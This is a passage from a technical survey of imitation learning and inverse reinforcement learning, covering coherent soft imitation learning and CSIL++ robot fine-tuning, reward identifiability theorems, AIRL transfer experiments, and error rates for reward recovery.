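For a soft-optimal expert that pays a penalty for departing from a prior policy p, taking logarithms of the policy gives Q(s,a) = α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s). The soft Bellman equation gives Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]. Setting the two equal and solving for the reward yields

r(s,a) = α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

With the value terms on the other side, this becomes

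α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s).

The right-hand side is the expert's reward after potential shaping, with V as the potential. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so an agent can train on the log ratio instead of the unknown reward. Watson and colleagues note that Jacq and colleagues (2019) and Cao and colleagues (2021) had derived similar formulas. With a plain entropy bonus, p drops out, and the log-policy reward is α log π(a|s).

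The formula holds in the junction example with α = 1 and no prior. The original soft values are V(A) = 2.099 and V(B) = 1.693, and the value at the end of the episode is zero.

| State and action | Expert's probability | Log-policy reward | V(s) − V(s') | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stop | 1/3 | −1.099 | 2.099 | 1 |
| A, go | 2/3 | −0.405 | 0.405 | 0 |
| B, left | 1/2 | −0.693 | 1.693 | 1 |
| B, right | 1/2 | −0.693 | 1.693 | 1 |

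The last column contains the true rewards. For an agent that trains on the log-policy rewards, every soft value is zero, because V(B) = log(1/2 + 1/2) and V(A) = log(1/3 + 2/3).

Going from the third column to the last requires the expert's values, which the clone does not supply. CSIL skips that step and uses the shaped reward, which it gets from supervised learning alone. AIRL's f equals this shaped reward once its learner matches the expert, but finding it takes a classifier and many rounds of practice.

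Watson and colleagues use a uniform prior, so an action's reward is positive if the clone takes it more often than chance and negative if the clone takes it less often. At the junction, the reward is log((2/3)/(1/2)) = 0.288 for going and −0.405 for stopping. At B, the reward is zero for both actions.

### Every policy is optimal for its own reward

This construction works for any policy, including a terrible one. Suppose an agent follows some policy π' and receives the log ratio of the clone π as its reward. After the penalty for departing from p, it is left with

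α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) − α log(π'(a|s)/p(a|s)) = α log(π(a|s)/π'(a|s)).

Averaged over the agent's own actions, this equals −α times the KL divergence of π' from π, so it is largest when π' = π. The clone is therefore optimal under this reward whether it drives well or badly. The argument does not depend on the dynamics either, which is why the same reward can mislead an agent after the environment changes.

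Training on this reward at temperature α would therefore achieve nothing. CSIL gets around this by using a lower temperature, β, for the second stage. The agent then maximises the expected sum of

−α KL(π' ‖ π) + (α − β) KL(π' ‖ p)

over the states it visits. (The version in the paper's appendix leaves a factor of α out of the second coefficient.) The first term keeps the agent close to the clone. The second rewards it for being in states where its behaviour differs from the prior. Since the first term ties it to the clone, those are mostly states in which the clone has learned something definite, which should be the demonstrated ones.

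A car that has strayed onto the verge shows the effect. In this example, α = 1, every state has two actions, and the prior is uniform. On the road the clone keeps to its lane 99% of the time, so that action's reward is log(0.99/0.5) = 0.683. There are no data on the verge, so the clone chooses at random there and both actions have zero reward. Steering back puts the car on the road for ten more steps, while driving on leaves it on the verge. At β = 1 the reward on the road exactly offsets the penalty, so the road is worth no more than the verge and the car steers back half the time. At β = 1/2 each step on the road is worth 0.34 after the penalty, so ten steps are worth 3.4 and the car steers back 99.9% of the time.

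The second stage thus adds knowledge of the dynamics, namely which actions lead back to familiar states, and an assumption that familiar states are good. It adds no evidence about what the expert wanted. If the clone has learned the wrong behavior from the demonstrations, further training will make the agent better at returning to the states where it repeats that behavior.

### Policies that admit ignorance

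The verge example works only because the clone chose at random where it had no data. Suppose the clone had instead driven straight on there with 99.9% probability. Driving on would then have a reward of 0.692 and steering back a reward of −6.2, and the car would almost never return to the road.

Ordinary neural networks have this problem. For continuous actions, a policy network usually outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that a network trained by cloning learns a sensible variance near the demonstrations, but that the variance collapses towards zero away from them, so the policy is most confident where it has the least data. Adding an entropy bonus to the cloning loss did not prevent the collapse, and averaging several networks did not fully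 prevent it.

False certainty makes the log ratio extreme. If actions range from −1 to 1 and the clone's standard deviation is 0.01, its preferred action has a coherent reward of about 4.4 at α = 1, while an action 0.5 away has a reward of about −1,246. The slope of the log-probability grows with the inverse of the variance, so the training gradients also explode.

Rudner and colleagues measured the effect in a related setting, where the agent receives the task's true reward and the clone serves only as the prior. In one task, a simulated hand has to unlatch and open a door. The priors they compared had the same mean action and differed only in variance. Taking the mean action alone succeeded about 80% of the time. With variances from standard neural-network methods, the trained agent succeeded at most 20% of the time. With the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes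 less certain with distance from its data, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The network variances had a floor of about 0.01, so a minimum variance is not enough if the prior's uncertainty doesn't also rise away from the data.

Exact Gaussian processes slow down as the dataset grows. With 15,000 data points, one round of training took Rudner and colleagues 47 seconds instead of 12. Watson and colleagues approximate an exact Gaussian process with a modified network called HETSTAT, short for "heteroscedastic stationary". "Heteroscedastic" means the variance depends on the state, and "stationary" means the distribution of actions has the same statistics in every state before training.

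The network first compresses the state to a few numbers, 12 in the locomotion experiments. It multiplies these by weights initially drawn at random from a Gaussian, then passes the results through a wide layer of periodic functions, such as triangle waves. With sine waves, the similarity between the layer's outputs for two states is approximately exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their compressed forms. The similarity is 0.61 at d = 1 and 0.0003 at d = 4. Training on one state therefore affects the policy in nearby states but hardly changes it in distant ones, where it stays close to its starting distribution.

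The approximation holds in theory only if the random weights stay fixed, but Watson and colleagues train them because the clone then fits the demonstrations much better. Distance is also measured between compressed states, so an unfamiliar state can still look familiar if the compression places it near a demonstrated one. The change was nevertheless necessary, because with standard networks the rewards varied so widely that training broke down before the researchers could complete a comparison.

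### The algorithm

CSIL has four steps:

1. Clone the expert with a stationary policy.
2. Freeze the clone's log ratio to the uniform prior and use it as the reward.
3. Train a critic, a network that estimates Q, on the demonstrations with this reward, so that its first estimates agree with the clone.
4. Run the policy in the environment and improve it by soft actor-critic. A fixed dataset of other experience can take the place of new runs.

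Cloning must stop early enough to leave the policy some randomness for exploration. When training the critic, Watson and colleagues penalize the slope of Q at the expert's actions, which encourages Q to peak there.

The working version also differs from the theory in step 4. Penalising departures from the uniform prior made the policies diverge, so Watson and colleagues penalise departures from the clone instead. With this change, the clone is no longer exactly optimal for its own reward, even at β = α. The best policy usually takes the clone's most probable actions more often than the clone does.

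"Coherent Soft Imitation Learning" also updates the reward during training, raising the average reward r on the demonstrations and lowering the average of r − 1 + exp(−r) on the agent's own transitions. That expression is smallest at r = 0, so lowering it pulls spurious rewards in unfamiliar states towards zero. These updates bring back a mild form of the adversarial game, but with a sensible initial reward. The refinement mattered most when there were few demonstrations.

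The coherent reward is usually positive on the expert's data, which would discourage the agent from finishing tasks that end on success. For these tasks, Watson and colleagues subtract an upper bound on the reward to make it negative everywhere. The shaping theorem does not cover this constant shift, which can change the optimal policy when episodes vary in length.

### From grid worlds to human demonstrations

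The first tests used small environments with known dynamics and needed no neural networks. The "dense" environment has four goals, and the agent can start anywhere. The "sparse" one has a single start, a single goal and a forbidden state with a large negative reward. Watson and colleagues trained the agents without wind, then tested them with and without a random wind that blew them off course.

| Environment | Expert | Cloning | Fixed classifier | Maximum-entropy IRL | GAIL | IQ-Learn | CSIL |
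|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, still | 0.266 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.244 | 0.257 |
| Dense, windy | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Sparse, still | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.131 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 |
| Sparse, windy | 0.052 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.044 |

Drift is easy to see in the sparse environment. The clone matches the expert in still air but loses almost all of its score in the wind, while CSIL keeps most of the expert's score. A simple classifier that separates demonstrated state-action pairs from all others does just as well there, so the benefit in this environment seems to come from rewarding familiar behaviour, with the exact size of the log ratio adding little.

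On four simulated locomotion tasks, CSIL roughly matched the best of five other imitation methods. It stood out more on tasks with a simulated robot hand that has 27 action dimensions, where the adversarial methods were unstable and CSIL matched or beat cloning. It could sometimes solve a task from one demonstration, even though the clone from that demonstration was ineffective. It did not reliably master Humanoid even with all 200 available demonstrations, which the researchers attribute to a poor clone. When the methods learned from a fixed dataset instead of practice, none solved the locomotion tasks from a few demonstrations.

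They also used human demonstrations of a robot arm lifting an object, placing a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. CSIL learned all three tasks when given the exact positions of the objects, though it needed up to 200 demonstrations. It learned only the first two from camera images, and the cloned policy was also inadequate on the third.

In control experiments, giving IQ-Learn a cloned start, a penalty for leaving the clone and a stationary policy improved it but did not make it fully stable, so CSIL's reward probably also helps. But a constant reward of +1 was enough to learn Hopper, where falling ends the episode, and a constant −1 was enough for lifting. Neither worked on the harder counterparts, Walker and the square nut. On the easiest tasks, part of CSIL's success may therefore come from the sign of the reward and the way episodes end.

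Exploration was another weakness of CSIL. In *IL-SOAR*, Viel, Viano and Cevher (2025) trained four critics instead of one and favoured actions on which the critics disagreed, since disagreement suggests that the agent has not tried an action enough. This improved CSIL on all four of their locomotion tasks, with 16 demonstrations each. Across the imitation methods they modified, the change roughly halved the number of episodes needed to reach the same performance, although they tuned the strength of this preference separately for each task.

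### Fine-tuning a large robot model

Robot policies have since become much larger, and many of them no longer output a simple Gaussian. According to Watson and Peters in *Sample-Efficient Online Imitation Learning using Pretrained Behavioural Cloning Policies*, CSIL would need such a policy to calculate the probability of an action, which standard diffusion models cannot do directly, and to return to its prior away from the data. Many of these policies also commit to a sequence of actions at once, so a critic would have to evaluate whole sequences.

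Scherer and colleagues avoided these requirements by leaving the large model alone. Their base policy was pi-0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, ten at a time. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations and froze it. They then cloned the same demonstrations with a much smaller stationary policy, which has its own image encoder and reacts at every step. The robot carries out the average of the two actions:

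a = ½ (a_pi-0.5 + a_small)

The coherent reward comes from the small clone, and only the small policy and its critic learn from practice. The optimality result applies to a clone acting alone, so it does not strictly cover this average. Scherer and colleagues also rebuilt the critic with newer normalisation methods, because the network weights in the original CSIL had grown out of control during training. They call the new version CSIL++.

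The test used six simulated tasks for a robot arm: fitting a square nut, using a coffee machine, tidying away a mug, threading, assembling several nuts and tidying away a hammer. Each task had 200 demonstrations, which software had generated from ten originals for every task except the square nut. Each method had five independent runs per task, with 500,000 steps of practice in each run.

Three of the competing methods, ResFit, Policy Decorator and PLD, use reinforcement learning to train a small correction to the base policy. Scherer and colleagues reimplemented PLD because its code was not public, and included only its reinforcement learning stage. A fourth method, XQC, started from the same small clone and the same data as CSIL++ but learned from the task's sparse reward, with no penalty for deviating from the clone. In the final comparison, pi-0.5 was trained on ten times as many demonstrations,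 without practising the task. The table shows median success rates in per cent.

| Method | Square | Coffee | Mug | Threading | Nut assembly | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 84 | 78 | 68 | 14 | 22 | 98 |
| pi-0.5, 2,000 demonstrations | – | 90 | 76 | 2 | 54 | 100 |
| CSIL++, averaged actions | 96 | 98 | 80 | 92 | 27 | 100 |
| CSIL++, residual actions | 94 | 78 | 66 | 94 | 26 | 100 |
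| ResFit | 96 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Policy Decorator | 96 | 68 | 76 | 78 | 4 | 92 |
| PLD | 82 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| XQC, averaged actions | 82 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| XQC, residual actions | 66 | 28 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 20 |

CSIL++ with averaged actions is the only method that maintained or improved pi-0.5's success rate on every task. The gain was large on threading, where pi-0.5 approached the hole along widely varying paths and the combined policy learned through practice to line up first. According to the paper's abstract, CSIL++ reached 90% or more on five of the six tasks, but the table shows only four, and pi-0.5 already had a 98% success rate on one of them. ResFit did better than CSIL++ on the mug task and slightly better on coffee. Its results on threading were split, with a median of zero and an upper quartile of 96%. On nut assembly, extra demonstrations helped far more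 than any form of practice.

The competing methods often lost much of pi-0.5's skill at the start of training and had to relearn it. PLD needed about 300,000 steps to recover on the hammer task, and ResFit dropped at first on four of the six tasks. CSIL++ with averaged actions showed no such drop, although evaluations were 50,000 steps apart and could have missed a short one. Early drops reduce average success over training even when a method recovers. Scherer and colleagues measured the area between each success curve and a perfect score, on a scale from 0 to 5. On the square nut task, this area was 0.29 for CSIL++ and 0.64 for ResFit, although both had the same final success rate.

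It is less certain that the coherent reward prevented the drop. XQC differed from CSIL++ in both the reward and the penalty for leaving the clone, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Scherer and colleagues mention a concurrent method, DICE-RL, that avoids unlearning with a similar penalty but no coherent reward. They estimate that CSIL++ learns about three times as fast as DICE-RL, which suggests that the reward may matter more for speed than for avoiding the drop. CSIL++ also had some information about the task beyond the demonstrations, because the simulator ended each episode on success and the rewards were always negative.

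The residual version of CSIL++ adds the small policy's output to pi-0.5's action instead of averaging the two. To clone the expert, the small policy has to learn the difference between the expert's action and pi-0.5's. If the expert moved by 0.50 and pi-0.5 predicts 0.48, the target is 0.02, which reflects pi-0.5's error more than the expert's behaviour. The probability of such a correction is therefore a poor measure of whether an action resembles the expert's. When Scherer and colleagues compared rewards on expert data with rewards on the robot's own attempts, the averaged version separated the two much more clearly. This is consistent with the averaged version doing better on the coffee and mug tasks. On threading, though, the residual version did slightly better and learned faster, so a clearer separation does not always produce a better policy.

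The real-world task was to push a cube along a marked track with a rounded tool that it easily slips off. Starting from a pi-0.5 model trained on 10,000 demonstrated steps, CSIL++ came close to perfect success within 50,000 steps of practice, or about 28 minutes of interaction. With 50,000 additional demonstrated steps instead, pi-0.5 reached only about 50% success, so practice was a better use of robot time than more teleoperation on this one task.

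CSIL++ still depends on the quality of its demonstrations. Learning is slow when the cloned policy is weak, and Scherer and colleagues warn that the reward reinforces the demonstrators' bad habits along with their skills. If the demonstrators hesitated before grasping an object, the robot is rewarded for hesitating too.

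## How much of the true reward is recovered

Many different rewards can train a robot to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour on the same task, which is all that a reward like CSIL's has to do. Learning what the expert was trying to achieve, or what the expert would do if the environment changed, requires finding the true reward among them. For a soft-optimal expert, it is known exactly how far demonstrations can narrow the choice.

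### Every reward that fits

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave this account for a single environment. Suppose an observer knows the expert's policy π exactly, along with the transition probabilities, the temperature α and a discount factor γ below 1. Pick any function v of the state and define

r_v(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')].

Cao and colleagues proved that π is soft-optimal for r_v, with soft value function v, and that every reward for which π is soft-optimal has this form.

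The policy π is soft-optimal for r_v. With v as the value function, Q(s,a) = r_v(s,a) + γE[v(s')] = α log π(a|s) + v(s). The smoothed maximum of these Q-values is α log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/α), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, and the soft-optimal policy exp((Q − v)/α) equals π. Conversely, any reward with π as its soft-optimal policy equals r_v when v is that reward's own soft value function, by the same calculation that gives the log-policy reward.

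Setting v to zero gives the log-policy reward. All the other rewards differ from it, and from each other, by potential shaping.

Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, which are the values of v in each state. The junction has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so v(A) and v(B) are free. More demonstrations at the junction would not determine them, since the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy.

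The entropy bonus reduces the ambiguity. Without it, if the expert always takes the best action, a reward of 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for every other action explains the behaviour as well as the true reward does, and the two can differ by more than shaping. Knowing α also fixes the scale of the reward.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also lets the reward depend on the next state, which adds to the ambiguity. A policy depends only on the average reward over next states, so a bet that pays +1 or −1 on a fair coin looks the same as a bet that pays nothing, unless the coin becomes biased.

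### Closing off B

Suppose someone closes B, so that "go" now ends the episode at once with no further reward. At A, "stop" still has reward 1 and "go" still has reward 0, so with α = 1 the expert chooses "go" with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. The table compares this probability with the predictions from two other rewards that fit the original behaviour perfectly.

| Reward | Probability of going, B open | Probability of going, B closed |
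|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Zero for every action | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Log-policy reward | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The log-policy reward for going is −0.405, which includes 1.693 for the value of reaching B. An agent trained on this reward still receives the 1.693 after the closure, even though "go" no longer leads anywhere. In general, the odds of going against stopping after the closure are 2 exp(−v(B)) under r_v. Since v(B) can be any number, the demonstrations are compatible with every probability of going strictly between 0 and 1.

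### Watching the expert in a second environment

The closure removes the ambiguity if the observer can watch the same expert after it. The expert then goes in 27% of runs, so the log-odds of going are −1. Since nothing now follows either action, this is the reward for going minus the reward for stopping. With B open, the log-odds were 0.693, which equalled the same difference plus V(B). So V(B) is 1.693, and the rewards at B are −0.693 + 1.693 = 1 each. Only the level of the two rewards at A remains unknown, and it cannot affect any choice as long as every run passes through A exactly once.

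A second expert with a different discount factor would identify V(B) equally well. With γ = 1/2 and B open, a soft-optimal expert goes in 46% of runs, which gives log-odds of −0.153. This is 0.847 lower than the patient expert's log-odds. The difference is half of V(B), so V(B) is again 1.693.

The general argument sets the two formulas for the shared reward equal:

α log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] = α log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')].

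This gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, nk in all, with 2n unknown values. In an infinite-horizon discounted task, one unknown always remains undetermined, because adding a constant to every reward changes no policy. Cao and colleagues showed that the reward is otherwise unique if the two environments are "value-distinguishing", meaning that without the policy terms, the equations have only solutions in which v₁ or v₂ is constant.

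That definition is hard to check directly. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) proved that it is satisfied exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1, and they extended this test to more than two experts. If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the test requires the actions to differ enough in where they lead. Specifically, only a constant function of the state can have an expected next value that, in every state, is the same for every action.

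On a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant from two experts whose moves went astray to different degrees, and also from two experts with different discount factors. They used exact policies and transition probabilities. When these are estimated, a small error can make a matrix whose rank is too low appear to pass the test, so they require a safety margin proportional to the error in the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues add that if the equations are close to degenerate, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

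Some rewards cannot be recovered however many experts the observer watches. For example, a farmer's actions don't affect the weather, so a bonus for sunny days would not change the farmer's choices in any climate, and an observer could not detect it by comparing climates. Rolland and colleagues proved that whenever the state includes such an exogenous variable, the reward is not identifiable even up to a constant.

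This matters in economics, where productivity, demand and prices often move independently of the person deciding. One example is a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. The model has 400 states, so recovering the reward from two experts would require a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. When the observer knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, the same two experts were enough to determine all three weights exactly, with no unknown constant left over.

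### Rewards that depend only on the state

The theorem behind AIRL uses another restriction, namely that the reward depends on where the agent is and not on what it does there. Take a deterministic environment with α = 1 and compare two actions a and b in the same state s, which lead to the states s_a and s_b. Both log-probabilities contain r(s) − V(s), so these terms cancel in the difference:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ(V(s_a) − V(s_b)).

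The observer can thus infer the difference in value between the two actions' destinations from how often the agent takes each action. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If all states are linked, the observer can work out V everywhere up to a constant, and then r up to a constant.

Fu and colleagues call this condition decomposability. Their theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic and decomposable, and that both the true reward and g in AIRL's discriminator depend only on the state. At the optimum, g then equals the true reward and h equals the soft value function, each up to a constant.

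The condition fails if, for example, every action in a day state leads to a night state and vice versa. Adding c to the reward in every day state and subtracting c/γ from the reward in every night state would not change any choice. If the agent could also stay put in each state, the states would no longer have to alternate and the condition would hold again.

Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues' condition is not precise enough about the role of actions when transitions are random. For example, if the agent has only one action, which can lead to any state, all the states are linked but the agent's behaviour gives no information about the reward. The exact condition is the same as for two discount factors, namely that only a constant function of the state may have the same expected next value under every action. It also assumes that some state-only reward fits the expert, which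 is not true of every policy.

A good fit also doesn't show that the true reward is state-only. At the junction, the true reward depends on the action, but a state-only reward reproduces the expert perfectly. That reward must be zero at B but can take any value at A. With B closed, the state-only restriction gives a unique prediction, that the expert will go half the time, but the correct figure is 27%.

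### AIRL's transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested recovery on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, in which any action in one state earned a reward of 1. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and an agent trained on it behaved optimally in a new environment with different transition probabilities. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage, and an agent trained on that did only slightly better than a random policy in the new environment.

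The second experiment used a maze in which a point had to get round a wall to reach a goal. The way round was on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action methods had learned rewards for following the old path, which was blocked.

In the best-known test, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it had to learn a new gait.

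| What they transferred to the disabled ant | Average score over five runs |
|---|---|
| Policy learned by GAIL | −58.8 |
| State-action reward from the whole-path method | −44.8 |
| State-only reward from the whole-path method | −43.4 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to turn and face the direction of travel, then crawl on its hind legs. None of the alternatives moved forward. The comparison with GAIL is uneven, though, because AIRL's ant could practise with its new body while GAIL's policy had to work unchanged. The whole-path method is also a weak comparison because it had already done poorly on the original task. Training on the true reward is a more informative comparison, and AIRL's reward brought the ant to about 41% of that score. So part of what mattered carried over to the new body, but this is far from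 recovering the reward up to a constant.

### Deadlines and known rewards

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount factor. With one decision left, an agent weighs only the immediate reward and whatever it receives at the end. With two left, it also considers the next state. If the reward does not change over time, the shift in behaviour as the deadline approaches separates immediate from future rewards.

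Kim and colleagues (2021) proved a result of this kind for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random transitions and to any known final reward. The agent must be able to be in any state at the last decision. The possible sequences of actions must also produce n linearly independent sets of expected visit counts, enough to solve for the n unknown values. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the agent can stay put in the starting state, can reach every state within d steps, and has at least d + 1 decisions to make. If it cannot stay put, two round trips whose lengths have no common factor are enough, but the agent needs more decisions. With round trips of two and three steps and every state one step away, seven decisions are enough.

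Econometricians more often assume that the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action, is known. GLADIUS adopts this assumption from them. With n states, it supplies n numbers, exactly as many as the policy leaves undetermined.

The assumption is most believable when one of the actions is to leave for good. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serial fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. Quitting earns nothing and leads to no further choices. With α = 1, the value of a given point in the story is then −log π(quit), so if a reader quits there one time in ten, the value is 2.3. The observer can then find the reward for reading on by subtraction. Lee and colleagues used AIRL with this restriction to predict how readers would respond to different pricing schemes.

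A wrong anchor does not reduce the fit, so it cannot be detected from the demonstrations. If the anchors at the junction were wrongly set to zero, the prediction with B closed would be 0.50. Rawat and Rust therefore call the assumption far from innocuous for predicting behaviour under new conditions.

### How fast the error falls

These theorems assume that the observer knows the policy exactly, but real datasets are finite. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves two results for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The squared error in the weights and the excess KL divergence between the expert's and learner's trajectory distributions both fall as 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrated trajectories. The excess is the amount by which the divergence exceeds the lowest value that any reward in the class could achieve. Earlier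 guarantees for IRL fell only as 1/√N, so reducing the bound tenfold took a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many.

The result holds for large enough N in tasks with a fixed number of steps and bounded features. The learner must know the environment well enough to solve the game between reward and policy. Any change in the weights must also change the soft-optimal behaviour, which rules out shaping. The expert does not have to visit every state or be soft-optimal for any reward in the class. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that, in deterministic environments where the model of the expert is correct, no method can improve on the 1/N rate for the weights.

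The theorem's measure of error gives less importance to weights that have little effect on behaviour. Suppose the only feature at the junction records stopping, α = 1, and the observer has 1,000 demonstrations. If the expert stops half the time, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.06. If the expert stops 99% of the time, the standard error is about 0.32, because changing the weight then hardly changes behaviour. The measure multiplies the squared error by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of stopping, and comes to 1/1,000 in both cases. A small error by this measure therefore guarantees good imitation in the original environment, but the weight may be too imprecise for an environment where it has more influence.

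Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that cloning, which fits a policy by maximum likelihood, is equivalent to IRL over the log-policy rewards of the candidate policies. Cloning can also achieve the 1/N rate if the expert's policy has a simple enough form. IRL does better when a few features describe the reward but the resulting policy is complicated, and cloning does better when the policy is simple but the reward takes many features to describe.

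When transitions are random, solving the game and maximising the likelihood are not always equivalent with finite data, which complicates the choice of IRL method. Solving the game is still a convex problem, but maximising the likelihood generally is not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect maximising the likelihood to make more efficient use of the data when the model is correct, and they leave open whether any method can be both data-efficient and practical to compute.

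*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) selects a reward without a list of features. It first estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood. Among all the rewards r_v that fit this policy, it then chooses the one with the smallest average square over the expert's visits. The target is therefore unique, but it need not be the true reward. At the junction, this rule would give every action a reward of zero, as IQ-Learn's penalty does.

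Their rate depends on the number of continuous quantities in the state, D, and on the smoothness of the expert's soft Q-function, m, which is roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error falls as N^(−2m/(2m+D)), where N is now the number of steps in one long demonstration. With m = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data when D = 2 and 64 times as much when D = 20.

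Belomestny and colleagues assume that the expert's path soon depends little on where it started and that the expert takes every action with at least some minimum probability. The rate also applies to an ideal calculation with known dynamics, and their practical version adds further errors. They prove that if every state has some chance of following every other, no method can achieve a better exponent, even if the observer knows the correct shaping function.

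Rawat and Rust report that GLADIUS's error is the sum of two terms, one inversely proportional to the amount of training and the other inversely proportional to the number of samples. This guarantee requires that GLADIUS's networks can represent the true functions exactly.

### Questions that do not need a unique reward

Any reward that fits the expert's behavior is enough for imitation in the same environment, because all such rewards have the same soft-optimal policy. The choice of reward can still affect how easily an agent learns that policy.

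Some predictions about new conditions are equally safe. If the reward for stopping at the junction rises by 1 and nothing else changes, the expert will stop with probability 0.58. Every reward that fits the original behaviour gives this probability, because adding the same amount to two rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged, so they still differ only by shaping. A planner could predict the effect of a known toll on drivers in this way, if the toll is in the same units as the reward. But if the reward for stopping is doubled, the prediction depends on which reward is used. The true reward again gives 0.58, while the zero reward gives 0.33 and the log-policy reward 0.14. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that establishes which kinds of prediction remain valid when the reward is not unique.

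A change in the dynamics is riskier, as the closure of B showed, but it does not always require the true reward. Rolland and colleagues proved that two experts are enough to predict optimal behaviour in a third environment exactly when watching a third expert there would not narrow the set of possible rewards further. They also express this as a condition on the ranks of matrices. The condition is easy to satisfy when one action leaves the state unchanged. Two experts with different discount factors are then enough to predict behaviour in the same environment at any other discount factor.

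In a grid world where wind was an exogenous variable, four experts who had faced different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for a new pattern, although the reward was still not unique. For the investing firm, two experts left the reward far from determined, but every reward compatible with both gave the right policy for a third environment in which the shocks to productivity were at least 15 times as large.

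## What the methods assume about the expert

Nearly all of these results about recovering a reward assume that the expert is soft-optimal and that the observer knows the expert's temperature, discount factor and beliefs about the environment. Imitation requires much weaker assumptions. How much a method assumes depends on what it uses the entropy bonus for.

### Two uses of the entropy bonus

An entropy bonus can describe the expert or regularise the learner, and several methods use the same formula for both. When it describes the expert, it implies that the expert takes worse actions at particular rates, and an observer who relies on it will misread an expert who errs in some other pattern. Using it as a regulariser implies nothing about the expert; it keeps the learner exploring and gives it a unique best policy.

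| Method | What the entropy bonus does | What requires a soft-optimal expert |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Defines the model that the learner fits to the demonstrations | Treating the fitted weights as the expert's preferences |
| GAIL | Regularises the learner, with a weight of zero in most of the original tests | Nothing |
| AIRL | Regularises the learner and gives the discriminator's f its meaning | Treating g as the expert's reward |
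| SQIL | Makes the learner's policy a softmax of Q | Nothing, since the rewards are constants |
| IQ-Learn | Regularises the learner and removes the need for an adversary | Treating the implied reward as the expert's |
| Coherent soft imitation learning | Turns the clone's action probabilities into a reward | Treating that reward as a shaped version of the expert's |
| GLADIUS | Describes the expert | The recovered reward |

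Imitation does not require the expert to be soft-optimal, because any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal when the reward is the log of that policy. If the reward can be anything, behaviour in a single environment therefore cannot contradict soft optimality. The assumption matters once the observer restricts the reward, for instance to a few features, or uses it to predict what the expert would do in other environments.

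### Three readings of a soft-optimal expert

Taken literally, the soft objective describes someone who values being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why people should. They mention a more plausible version by Matejka and McKay (2015), in which learning about the options takes effort, and entropy measures that effort. This version also leads to softmax choices, but only for a single decision. Extending it to a sequence of decisions would require modeling what the person learns along the way.

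Skalse and Abate suggest that the entropy bonus roughly captures bounded rationality. Their example is a traveller who takes a direct train although a route with connections would be slightly faster, because missing a connection would add more time than the faster route saves. Whether the bonus has this effect depends on how the modeller lists the actions. Suppose that α = 1, the direct train is worth 2, and the other route is worth 2.2 if the traveller makes the connection and 0 otherwise. With one action for each outcome, the other route has a soft value of log(e^2.2 + 1) = 2.31. If the direct train also offers two actions, say reading and sleeping, its soft value is 2 + log 2 = 2.69 and the traveller takes it 60% of the time. If it offers only one, its soft value is 2 and the traveller takes it 42% of the time.

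Economists derive the same formulas without assuming that the expert values randomness. In Rust's (1987) dynamic discrete choice model, which extends McFadden's (1973) work on one-off choices, every action a receives a private shock ε(a) before each choice, and the expert picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a).

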